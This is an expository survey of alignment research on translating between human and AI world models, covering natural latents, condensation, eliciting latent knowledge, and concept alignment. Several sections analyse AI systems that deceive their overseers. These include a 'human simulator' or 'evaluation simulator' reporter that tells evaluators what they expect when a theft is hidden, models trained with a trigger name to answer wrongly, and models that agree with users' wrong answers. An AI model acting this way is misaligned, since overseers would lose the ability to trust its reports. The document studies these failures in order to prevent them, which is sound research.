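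The first batch's median is nearly redundant. The first batch determines it, and the second, which usually has the same median, leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. As a rough check, 1,000 flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That has a probability of about 6%, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median. A more careful calculation halves this bound to 0.058 bits because the first batch leaves no uncertainty.

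The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. They share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one. Someone who knew only that heads had been more common would still learn a lot about the second batch from seeing 900 heads in the first. The exact bias does mediate, but no finite number of flips reveals all of its decimal places. The best candidate for a natural latent is the bias rounded to a sensible number of digits.

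A variable becomes more natural as it leaves more traces. One thermometer at the weather station leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether the sun was shining. If the second observable is no better, the bound is 1.62 bits, which is useless because the uncertainty was only 1 bit to begin with. With fifty such instruments whose errors are independent, we can group them into two observables of twenty-five instruments each. Each group then leaves less than 0.03 bits of uncertainty, and the bound falls to about 0.05 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping because their bound gets worse as the number of separate observables grows.

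### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that a group of observables has in common. A world model contains many overlapping concepts, some relevant to nearly all observations and others to only a few. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with whole systems of such concepts.

Demski's review of the theory, *Condensation*, explains it by analogy to an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The set of notebooks is judged only by how much text the clerk has to fetch, and less is better.

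Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and another is about population dynamics. To put made-up numbers on Demski's example, each answer needs 50 pages of its own plus the same 100 pages on differential equations. The clerk then has to fetch this many pages:

| | Fluid mechanics | Population dynamics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| One notebook for each question | 150 | 150 | 300 |
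| A shared notebook on differential equations | 150 | 150 | 200 |

The third arrangement needs no more pages than the others, whatever the visitor asks. Keeping one notebook for each question, which a commenter suggested would always be perfect, duplicates the shared pages when a visitor asks both. Ordinary compression doesn't favour the third arrangement. It minimises the total length, so the result can be a single block of text that someone has to unpack completely before answering anything.

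Eisenstat's paper states the idea in terms of probabilities. The questions become given variables X₁, …, Xₙ, the notebooks become latent variables, and entropy replaces the number of pages. Whenever the clerk fetches a notebook, every notebook that has all the same tags and more comes with it. The first notebook can therefore rely on the others, as a book on fluid mechanics relies on calculus. This leads to the conditioned score for a set of questions A:

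score(A) = Σ H(L | all latents with every tag of L and more), summed over each latent L with a tag in A.

The score cannot be lower than H(X_A), the entropy of the answers. If it equals H(X_A) for every set of questions, the condensation is perfect.

Eisenstat proved that perfect condensations of the same variables must agree. For any set of tags, the group of all latents in one system that have at least those tags determines the corresponding group in the other system, and vice versa. Two people may divide the information in a group differently, but they can't disagree about what information the group contains. If their condensations are only approximately perfect, the groups match approximately.

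Natural latents are a special case. If Λ is a natural latent over X₁, …, Xₙ, we can put Λ in a notebook with every tag and give each Xᵢ a notebook of its own for whatever Λ leaves out. The score is then

H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ) = H(Λ, X_A) = H(X_A),

where the sum covers the questions in A. The first step uses mediation and the second uses redundancy. This condensation is perfect, so two people who each find a natural latent must agree on it, as Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also implies.

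A perfect condensation doesn't always exist, even approximately. Consider a hall light that is on when its two switches are in the same position. If each switch is independently equally likely to be up or down, no two of the three facts (the position of each switch and whether the light is on) share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. But any two of them determine the third. A visitor who asks about everything must therefore read 3 bits from three separate notebooks, although the answers contain only 2 bits of information.

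For less tidy cases, Eisenstat proposes a weaker condition in *Research directions in condensation* (2026). In an "almost perfect" condensation, a concept must be recoverable from any sufficiently large share of the observations it contributes to, but need not be recoverable from each one. For example, suppose each observation reports only the sum of two rolls from different biased dice. No single sum reveals the bias of a die, but enough of them do. If two systems satisfy this condition, and the concepts within each system contribute to clearly different sets of observations, the two systems' concepts should match one to one. Without that separation, a small number of concepts in one system still determines each concept in the other.

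Even this condition is too strict for many ordinary scenes. We might have one concept for the position of a tree and another for the shape of a branch. Recovering the tree's position should require a reasonably thorough look at the tree, but it shouldn't require looking at the branch. Both are possible if the branch is much smaller than the tree, but the two requirements conflict if their sizes are similar. Eisenstat considers his dice example rather artificial and would like more natural ones.

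Demski's other reservations are that the theory ignores how much computation is needed and that real minds may not retrieve information by matching tags. Demski also reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and is more interested in what agents have in common than in a single correct way to represent the world. The mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, because a perfect condensation, where one exists, is essentially the single correct representation.

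### Things people value that leave few traces

Redundancy is a hard condition for human values to meet. If Alice's friend went missing ten years ago, there may be nothing at home that reveals whether the friend is alive. Bob could then predict everything Alice will ever see without a variable for the friend's survival. The proof that only natural latents guarantee translation shows that when a variable isn't redundant, it is always possible for Bob to have a model that predicts what Alice sees without it.

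Choosing X₁ and X₂ from a wider set of observables helps, and neither agent needs to have seen them as long as their models agree about them. A living person pays rent, buys food and talks to neighbours, so "alive" may be nearly natural over the events of two different weeks in a distant town. This works well for a friend's survival, but less well for a person's last thoughts, or for whether someone meant a promise that circumstances never tested. Other values concern how facts fit together. For example, a reader might learn from a man's diary that he loves a woman, and from her diary that she loves him, but would need both to learn that the love is mutual.

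Theorems about machine learning have similar conditions. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that a language model's internal representations are linear mixtures of the log-probabilities of human-interpretable concepts, provided that the text nearly determines those concepts and the possible next words are varied enough. The first condition is easier to satisfy than redundancy because it doesn't require separate parts of the text to determine the concept. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) shows that a learner can recover hidden concepts by comparing sufficiently diverse classes of observations. If the classes aren't diverse enough for some concepts, the learner may still recover others. Neither result makes it possible to recover a concept that makes no difference to the data.

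The example of the patient who wants to be well shows a different limitation of the theorem. Let X₁ be a laboratory test for the virus and X₂ her report of her symptoms. Among past patients the two always agreed, so "ill" is an exact natural latent, and the theorem guarantees that the AI system can translate it. Then the system gives her the painkiller, and she reports no symptoms although the test is still positive. The guarantee held only for the probabilities in the past data, which no longer apply once the system has intervened.

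If the observables include patients who took painkillers, "ill" is no longer natural, but there are two good candidates to replace it. The virus is natural over two separate laboratory tests, and the symptoms are natural over what she reports in the morning and in the afternoon. The theory usefully identifies both, but it doesn't determine which one she meant. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. This may be easy for two people in conversation, but it is harder for an AI system that optimises a goal, because the system may create situations in which concepts that had always applied together no longer do.

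An agent that copes well with such changes needs to know what causes what. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt represent an agent's task as a causal influence diagram with one decision. They consider shifts that change how individual variables behave, as the jammed wind gauge did. If the agent decides optimally under a large enough family of shifts, then for almost all such tasks one can reconstruct from its decisions the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the utility. If the agent's regret is small, so is the error in the reconstruction. A system that kept diagnosing patients correctly through new epidemics and faulty tests would therefore have to know that the virus causes the symptoms. However, the theorem presupposes the variables in the diagram, which the modeller chooses and uses to define both the shifts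 and the utility. It can therefore show that a robust agent has the right arrow between "virus" and "symptoms", but not that the agent has anything corresponding to what the patient means by "ill". The theorem also assumes that the decision has no effect on the other variables that affect the utility, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but not for a treatment.

### When one agent predicts better than the other

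A capable AI system is useful partly because it predicts things people can't, so it won't agree with its principal about all observables. Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that approximate agreement isn't enough to guarantee that the two share a concept.

One example is a channel that carries a message of a million random bits, where X₁ is the input and X₂ is the output. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and X₂ equals X₁. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and X₂ is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. In Alice's model, the message itself is a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit. In Bob's model, the input and output have nothing in common, so an empty variable is a natural latent with an equally small error. Their latents differ by a million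 bits, but the divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits.

Fifty bits is a lot of evidence about a single yes-or-no question but very little over a large body of data. The person who modelled a 90% coin as fair was wrong by 0.53 bits per flip, which would add up to 50 bits after 94 flips. An AI system that predicts each of many events slightly better than a person does will soon differ from that person by much more than 50 bits.

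Some readers doubted that this counts as a failure. One pointed out that a short paper describing a decisive experiment can rightly transform how researchers understand the brain, so a few bits of evidence should sometimes change a person's concepts. The same reader thought Alice and Bob lived in very different worlds, and that people and language models probably don't differ that way. Both points are fair, but a decisive experiment like this also causes an ontological crisis, so a theory of translation needs to cover it.

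Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix. Each agent builds its latent by resampling, redrawing each observable from its probability distribution given the others, rather than using any natural latent. Alice's latent then usually contains the message but has a tiny chance of containing noise, while Bob's usually contains noise but has a tiny chance of containing the message. Alice and Bob still disagree enormously about which values to expect, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value would imply about the channel, which is closer to an ordinary disagreement. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a bound of this kind for any two distributions, but it grows with the number of variables, and they describe it as mediocre.

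Another approach is to look for concepts that hold across different models. According to a theorem in *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, if a latent is approximately natural over a weighted mixture of several models, and stays natural when the weights change, it is approximately natural in each model separately. A commenter illustrates this with an average of several models of share prices. If "market conditions" passes the test, every model in the average takes market conditions into account. If one of the models just outputs random prices, the test fails. Designers unsure how an AI system models the world could test a concept across all the models they could think of, though the system's actual model would have to be among them.

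The simplest remedy is to require agreement only about X₁ and X₂, which is all the theorem needs. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents may disagree about other observables. A physician in 1600 and a modern doctor expect very different things from bloodletting, but they could agree on how likely a patient who feels hot now is to feel hot in ten minutes, and "fever" is roughly natural over those two observations. The modern doctor's model must therefore contain fever in some form, as long as it explains why the observations are correlated.

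The same reasoning provides a test for doubtful concepts. If the balance of the humours had been natural over observations that the old physician predicted correctly, modern medicine would have to contain it too. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this test to check whether their own concepts are likely to survive the next theory. Restricting the observables works well for fevers, trees and bicycles, but less well for values that depend on things people predict badly, such as how a treatment will affect someone's life over thirty years. People would most like an AI system's help with those cases.

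### Which concepts the theory has covered

Most of the examples in this literature are physical. In June 2026, a newcomer to the subject complained about this in *A Test Suite for Concepts*, which praises the goal of the research but finds big gaps in the work. Wentworth and Lorell repeatedly use gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins. They rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although much of the debate about alignment concerns such values. Yudkowsky, for example, worries that an AI system might share none of people's reflective concepts, and Charlie Steiner worries that there will be too many candidate concepts for human values.

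The post proposes a standard list of concepts on which to test each new piece of mathematics. The list includes a volume of gas, oranges, balls in general and a particular ball called Bluey, dogs in general and a particular dog called Fido, monogamy, and consciousness. For now, it leaves out verbs, adjectives, and relations such as causality. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a follow-up by the same author, discusses why the theory uses probabilities to describe concepts.

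Readers responded mainly with harder cases. One suggested chairs. Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats look quite different, and we group them because one person can sit on them, so a mind without a human body might have no use for the category. Another mentioned studies in which people sort objects mostly by shape, while dogs rely more on size and texture. The author agreed that an agent's senses, experiences and goals affect its concepts, but hoped that some concepts are so useful that almost every agent will acquire them, and expected experiments to settle the question eventually.

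The most important suggestion was honesty, which many plans for safe AI depend on. A person who sets an ant trap deceives the ants, but we wouldn't normally call that dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as creatures we communicate with. The reader who raised this feared that a superintelligent system might see people in the same way. Others compared an ambush in war with waving a white flag and then attacking. Both are deceptive, but only the second abuses a signal that both sides want to be able to trust. One reply was that the meaning of "honesty", like that of "pest" or "contamination", includes a value judgement. If so, an agent with different values might count different acts as honest even if it agreed with us about all the facts.

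A commenter on *The Plan* objects more broadly that concepts such as love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural for humans because of how human minds work, and less natural for an AI system. The commenter also thinks that the theory generalises too quickly from a few examples and lumps together different things, such as a particular rigid object and a category like "tree".

A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that people talk, argue and make decisions about honesty all the time, so their concept of it affects much of their behaviour. An AI system that predicts people well will therefore need some variable that tracks what they call honest, even if it has no other use for the category. But what people call honest depends on what they know, and they may call a skilful deception honest until somebody discovers it. A system that tracked only the label could become a human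 simulator. People need the variable that their judgements would follow if they knew all the facts, and nobody has yet shown that this variable satisfies either condition for a natural latent.

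## Training a system to report in human terms

Designers might not have to write down the translation between two world models if they could train a system to produce it. They could ask the system questions in ordinary language and reward it for correct answers, but only where they can check the answers themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, examines what a system trained this way might learn.

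### The vault and the diamond

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery with the help of a predictor. This learned model takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they like.

Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. If a plan ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the footage looks just as good as if the diamond were safe. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that can use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"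 If the reporter is honest, people can reject a bad plan without understanding how it works.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases so simple that people are sure what happened. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that people could easily spot any attempt to tamper with the camera. The designers would then hope that the reporter also answers honestly in harder cases.

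To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both use probabilistic graphs, like the one for the weather station. The person's graph has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". In the predictor's graph, a variable for each point in space records what is there. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's graph and converts its coordinates into one of the location values in the person's graph. The translator is a translation map like de Blanc's, but it is learned from examples.

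A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them. The two reporters answer the question about the pedestal as follows:

| What happens | Footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
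| A theft hidden by a fake | Diamond | No | Yes | None |

If every label is correct, the human simulator and the direct translator both match all of them and earn the same training score. If the labelers make predictable mistakes, the human simulator scores higher. With 10,000 labels, of which ten are wrong in ways it can predict, it matches all of them and the direct translator misses ten. According to Christiano and colleagues, De Blanc's method for matching two models has the same weakness. It would match a state with tampered cameras to the state it looks like, because that best reproduces what the person expects to see.

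### Better labels

One remedy is to label harder cases. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits one that an observer overlooks. A reporter that simulates the observer will get the label wrong. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred weaknesses will get it right, and will still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

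AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues find that even honest assistants could leave some of a network's knowledge unexplained, because training a network may produce useful knowledge more efficiently than any process that also explains it. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold could take far less computation to train than one that can explain why they fold that way.

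People could go further and adopt whatever model predicts best, whether or not they understand it. But the best model may contain no variable for diamonds or robbers, and then they can't use it to label anything except the footage. The search for better data therefore runs into ontology mismatch again. Christiano and colleagues compare having such a model to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. Once people found the right correspondence between the code and everyday life, they might easily recognise it. However, Christiano and colleagues want a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any model, and they don't have one.

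### Penalties on complexity and computation

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, training might favour the direct translator in some other way. One option is to minimise

errors + λ × complexity,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Both reporters make no errors, so the simpler one wins. This looks promising because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of the world as people see it, while a direct translator needs only a rule for each concept.

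The counterexample is a very large predictor. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, but the direct translator's can grow with the predictor. For illustration, suppose the simulator needs ten million parameters and the translator needs 100 for each variable in the predictor. The translator is then simpler only if the predictor has fewer than 100,000 variables. The penalty would therefore start to favor the simulator just as the predictor became too complex for humans to understand.

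A penalty on computation is harder to defeat. The translator can reuse the predictor's inferences about what is happening, while the simulator has to redo the person's reasoning from the footage. But if the training questions require only easy reasoning, the amount of computation the simulator needs stays fixed, and with a large enough predictor, translation again takes more computation than simulation. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of hard questions could prevent this.

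They also consider penalizing the reporter for every part of the predictor's computation that it relies on. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, whereas the simulator seems to need the final footage. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter can therefore reduce its penalty by answering "safe" at that point.

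### The prize proposals

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for remedies that still worked in the counterexamples it had listed. Its *ELK prize results* record 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. They also give a new counterexample to each main family of winning proposals.

Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. In one example, a robber commits a series of thefts, each time raising a screen in front of the camera. This takes one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames on the tenth attempt. A direct translator gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth thefts, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe".

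To apply this penalty, designers need to measure how close two situations are, and the natural measure is the similarity of the predictor's internal states. But a predictor might store its beliefs as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" would then change its internal state only slightly while greatly changing the world it describes, so an honest translator's answers would have to change sharply too.

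Other entrants proposed training a series of gradually more complex predictors and allowing each reporter to differ only slightly from the one before. Direct translation may be the simplest way to report on the first predictor, and after that it might always be easier to update the translator than to replace it with a simulator. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest.

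Training a translator becomes harder when the predictor learns a completely different way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, one can predict each cell separately or follow "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid. The predictor could give a new method very little weight at first, but the translator would immediately need a full set of new translations for it. Adding a human simulator for the new method may be easier. The result would probably be a mixture that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates human answers for the rest. This resembles an ontological crisis during training.

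Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor thinks, so they reject a proposal if they can find one coherent way it could fail. None of these counterexamples shows that real training would produce the bad reporter, and a method they reject might still work on the systems people build. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a method exists that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

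### How this differs from ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case of eliciting latent knowledge in which the predictor reasons with an unfamiliar probabilistic model, and the main task is to find how that model corresponds to the human one. The general problem is broader because a trained network may not contain such a clear-cut model. It might build new models as it runs, or run its own goal-directed search. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty.

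In another respect, their problem is narrower than the diamond maximiser's. Earlier work on ontology identification often looked for translations that would remain correct in very strange situations. Christiano and colleagues want only correct answers to questions that already mean something to people, when the answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. They considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification".

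Christiano and colleagues illustrate the limit of their problem with miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. If ten guests fall ill after a party, a reporter serving people who believe in miasma should say that it was present, because the pattern the word describes has a real cause. If a poisoner got the guest list and attacked each guest separately, the reporter shouldn't blame miasma. But Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a mistake about miasma as a failure of their method, because the concept is too vague. They exclude the balance of the humours from their problem for the same reason.

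They hope that narrow answers will be enough to make powerful AI safe. In their view, if AI systems keep people alive and well, people can work out the harder questions later, and if it ever becomes unclear whether people are healthy, something has already gone wrong. This seems too optimistic, because it is unclear whether someone who carries a virus without symptoms is healthy, and such infections are common even when nothing else has gone wrong.

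### The theorem of Friedl and colleagues

In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues proved a formal version of the informal argument about the two reporters. They represent the environment as a causal influence diagram. A training strategy consists of a reward function, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm, and the reward can depend only on what the developers observe.

In the weather example, the developers see the same readings as the system. They can check an answer about temperature but not one about sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. Any grade for an answer about sunshine has to come from someone's judgement of the readings.

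The theorem relies on a distinction between truth and honesty. An answer y to a question about Y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the most probable value according to the system's own model, given its observations o:

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′.

After a warm reading, the probability of sunshine was about 0.73, so "sunny" is the honest answer, though it is false about 27% of the time. Friedl and colleagues prove that the honest answer and the true answer coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations are enough to settle the question. This is encouraging because developers can reward truth more easily than honesty.

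Friedl and colleagues prove that when developers make predictable mistakes in training, every system that performs optimally is dishonest. It becomes an evaluation simulator, their more general term for a human simulator. Suppose the developers judge sunshine by the thermometer alone and so call warm days sunny even when the rain gauge makes that unlikely. A system that can predict this mistake scores best by giving the developers' answer.

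The main theorem covers developers who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose they learn to use all three instruments perfectly, and calm weather usually means sunshine. After training, the wind gauge jams at "no wind". The system knows about the jam but the developers don't, so they overestimate how often the sun shines. An honest system and an evaluation simulator would both have scored perfectly in training, but the honest system now allows for the jam, while the simulator gives the answer the developers expect.

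The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The two goals have the same best policies under every condition used in training. A system that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore optimal in training, so a training strategy that does not distinguish between optimal systems may produce it.

The theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the bad outcome can't be ruled out with certainty, but not how likely that outcome is, and it applies only to strategies that are indifferent between equally capable systems. It therefore doesn't exclude penalties on complexity or computation, which favor some of those systems over others. The theorem does establish that perfect labels aren't enough by themselves, which is also why Christiano and colleagues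 turned to penalties.

Friedl and colleagues assume throughout that the system's model has the same variables as the true model of the environment. Without this assumption, honesty needs a new definition. For example, if the system has no variable for sunshine, P_A(Y = y | o) isn't defined, and they ask what an honest answer would mean.

A more detailed model causes a different problem. Suppose the patient has taken the painkiller, and the system is certain that she has the virus and no symptoms. "She is ill" is then the honest answer under two of the four translations of "ill" that fit the system's data, and a lie under the other two. Uncertainty about her body does not explain the difference.

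The impossibility result would still hold under an ontology mismatch, since a method that worked for all pairs of models would also have to work for pairs that share their variables. The encouraging result would no longer hold, because knowing everything about the virus and the symptoms wouldn't be enough to determine which answer was true.

### Would automatic identification prove too much?

Suppose someone did find an automatic method for getting reliable answers beyond the cases that people can label. A response to the 2021 report argues that such a method would be too powerful to be believable. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and a limited set of easy cases that people can answer perfectly. The method must satisfy two conditions:

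- It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may make the opposite mistake.
- It answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

People could then repeat the method, each time adding its new "yes" cases to the easy set, training another predictor and reporter, and accepting a "yes" from any of the reporters so far. The combination stays safe because no reporter in it ever gives a wrong "yes". If the method can always find another "yes" case while any remain, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly.

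Some of those cases would require people to revise their concepts. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event who distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots had to decide how to treat a very experienced foreign pilot without a local licence. More than one answer was reasonable, depending on what they wanted the distinction to do. A method would need to know people's purposes to handle all such cases, but its data contained only answers to plain factual questions. According to the argument, no method could handle them all from a finite, narrow dataset.

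This is not a proof, partly because nobody has shown that the process would ever answer every case. Each round might add less than the one before.

Commenters also challenged the assumption that every case has a true answer. If a plan takes the diamond apart and rebuilds it molecule by molecule, the reporter can label the question ambiguous, and the system can pick another plan. A more technical objection targets the assumption that a suitable predictor always exists for a larger easy set. If the cases include ambiguous ones, this assumption is already doubtful, so its strange consequences are weak evidence about ontology identification. If all the cases are unambiguous, a perfect reporter needs no special knowledge of what people value. This objection seems to defeat the argument as a proof of impossibility.

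The remaining difficulty is that a reporter must recognise where the clear cases end. Suppose a robot surgeon turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. Similar changes, such as rotating a dog or replacing a diamond with its mirror image, are harmless. An owner who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules wouldn't think to include the mirrored dog in the training data. One commenter suggested that a reporter could at least safely accept the logical consequences of its training examples. It could, but those consequences wouldn't cover many new cases, and the dog example shows how hard it is to go further without knowing why people ask whether a dog is healthy.

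### Interpretations that make every answer true

A reporter might also learn a translation that fits the labels people gave it but is unrelated to what they meant. Suppose a predictor has a million yes-or-no features that behave like independent coin flips, and people have labelled 20 cases. The chance that any particular feature matches all 20 labels is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so about one feature should match by luck. If the reporter may also use rules of the form "these two features differ", there are about 500 billion possible pairs, and nearly 480,000 of them should match by luck.

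More labels make these coincidences very unlikely. With 60 labels, the expected number of lucky pairs is below one millionth. But a more flexible reporter could first predict the teacher's answer and then select an interpretation of the predictor's features that makes that answer true. This reporter would match any number of labels, and its answers would be no more informative than a human simulator's.

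The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the same problem about human language in the late 1970s. His model-theoretic argument is roughly that if a theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, the theory's words can be assigned to those things in a way that makes the whole theory true. He later reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, but the sentence is still true in exactly the same possible situations. Making the right sentences true is therefore not enough to determine what words refer to.

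David Lewis replied in the 1980s that some candidate referents are more eligible than others because they are more natural. On his view, "cat" refers to cats and not to Putnam's strange alternative because cats form a more natural class. Putnam had already objected that any such constraint on reference is just more theory, whose words can also be reinterpreted. Lewis answered that natural divisions in the world limit what our words can refer to, whether or not we accept a sentence that says so.

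Lewis's argument is the stronger one in the case of a reporter. The reporter can reinterpret the sentence "'diamond' refers to something natural" like any other training label, but a penalty built into training affects it however anyone interprets the words. Designers still need to find the right penalty. Lewis thought that the most natural properties were those of basic physics, and that other properties were less natural the longer it took to define them from those. By that standard, "diamond" could need a long definition in terms of the basic variables of an AI system's model. A penalty on long definitions could then favour a human simulator, as it did for the very large predictor. Natural latents offer a different standard, based on how many separate observations reveal a variable.

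Another possibility is to train the reporter on the judgements of researchers who study the network's internals. These researchers could watch a feature develop during training, and would have reasons for matching it to "diamond" beyond getting correct answers. Christiano and colleagues think this leaves the main question open, because researchers also need some way to choose between rival interpretations when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network.

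### Experiments on eliciting knowledge

Researchers can study part of the problem by training a model to give wrong answers in known circumstances. In *Eliciting latent knowledge from quirky language models* (2024), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested whether simple classifiers could read the correct answers from the models' internal activity. Measured by how well it separated true statements from false ones, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the classifier. This is good evidence that a model can keep usable information about the truth while outputting something else. However, the researchers knew the right answers and had the concepts needed to check them.

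Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to change what the model says by attaching a description of the evaluator and its flaws to each training example. When people later use the model, the description is of a good evaluator. They hope the model will learn how its answers should depend on the evaluator, and can then extrapolate to a better evaluator than any it saw in training.

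In one experiment, they trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on politically slanted articles. One version saw labels that correctly described each article's slant, another saw shuffled labels, and a third saw none. They then asked each version for unbiased answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts that approached the same topic from opposite sides. Another language model graded how even-handed the answers were:

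| Model | Even-handed answers |
|---|---|
| No labels | 49.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% |
| Before this training | 82.0% |

The correct labels therefore prevented a little under half of the damage done by the slanted articles. Harris and colleagues warn that the grader may have favoured a familiar style, because it came from the same family as the model that wrote the articles.

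The other experiment is closer to the problem of the two reporters. A model sees a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and must say whether the answer is right. If the user is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s measures how easily the evaluator is fooled. If the user is right, the model gets at least 1 for agreeing and nothing for disagreeing. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If it was spread evenly over that range, a model that couldn't see s would get an average of 1 whether or not it agreed with a wrong answer, so the reward would not favor disagreeing.

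Harris and colleagues then tested the models with a label they hadn't seen in training, which marked the evaluator as impossible to fool. The model with correct labels accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for the model without labels and 47.6% for the one with shuffled labels. Its overall accuracy was 73.8%, against 51.5% without labels. But the results varied a lot between training runs, and the model learned to use the label well in only six of the nine.

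This shows that a model can sometimes extrapolate to a stricter evaluator than any it met in training. But the extrapolation was fairly small, because training already rewarded the model for rejecting wrong answers whenever s was below 1. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar prize proposal, in which designers label each example with the quality of its evaluator and then give the model a label for a much better evaluator. It objected that the model may learn the process that produced the labelled data, and then behave badly when given a label that this process could never have produced. One-digit addition is too simple to test that objection, since no evaluator in the experiment had concepts that the others lacked.

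Neither Mallen's experiments nor those of Harris and colleagues test concepts that people lack. An experiment could do so with labellers who have a poorer vocabulary than the researchers. The labellers might know only "well" and "ill", while the predictor distinguishes the virus from the symptoms. The researchers could then check whether the reporter identified an infection without symptoms, chose one meaning of "ill" without disclosing the choice, or repeated what the labellers would have said.

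## Inferring what people value from the wrong set of concepts

A system that tries to learn what people value from their choices or ratings can also misread sensible behaviour if it assumes that labellers with a limited vocabulary think in its own variables.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an example about young children, who believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one even after watching someone pour equal amounts into both. A child who wants as much juice as possible therefore picks the tall glass. An observer who assumes she knows the amounts are equal has to conclude that she likes tall glasses. The observer might then give her less juice in an even taller glass, and she would probably be pleased, even though she wanted more juice.

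### Planning with a simplified model

Standard inverse reinforcement learning can misread what a person values, because it assumes that she plans, at least approximately, with the correct model of her task. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analyse what happens if she plans with a simpler one. For example, someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one while waiting to cross the road. To an observer who assumes that she does know, she seems to want a bicycle to hit her.

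Let R be a possible reward function, ζ the path the person takes, and T the true probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. The standard observer calculates

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T) · P(R),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Rane and colleagues replace T with the person's construal T̃, a simplified version of the task that leaves out details she overlooks or ignores to save effort. The observer doesn't know her construal either, so it infers both together:

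P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

For each pair of a reward function and a construal, the observer works out how a person with both would plan and how likely they would be to take the path. It then adds up the results for each reward function.

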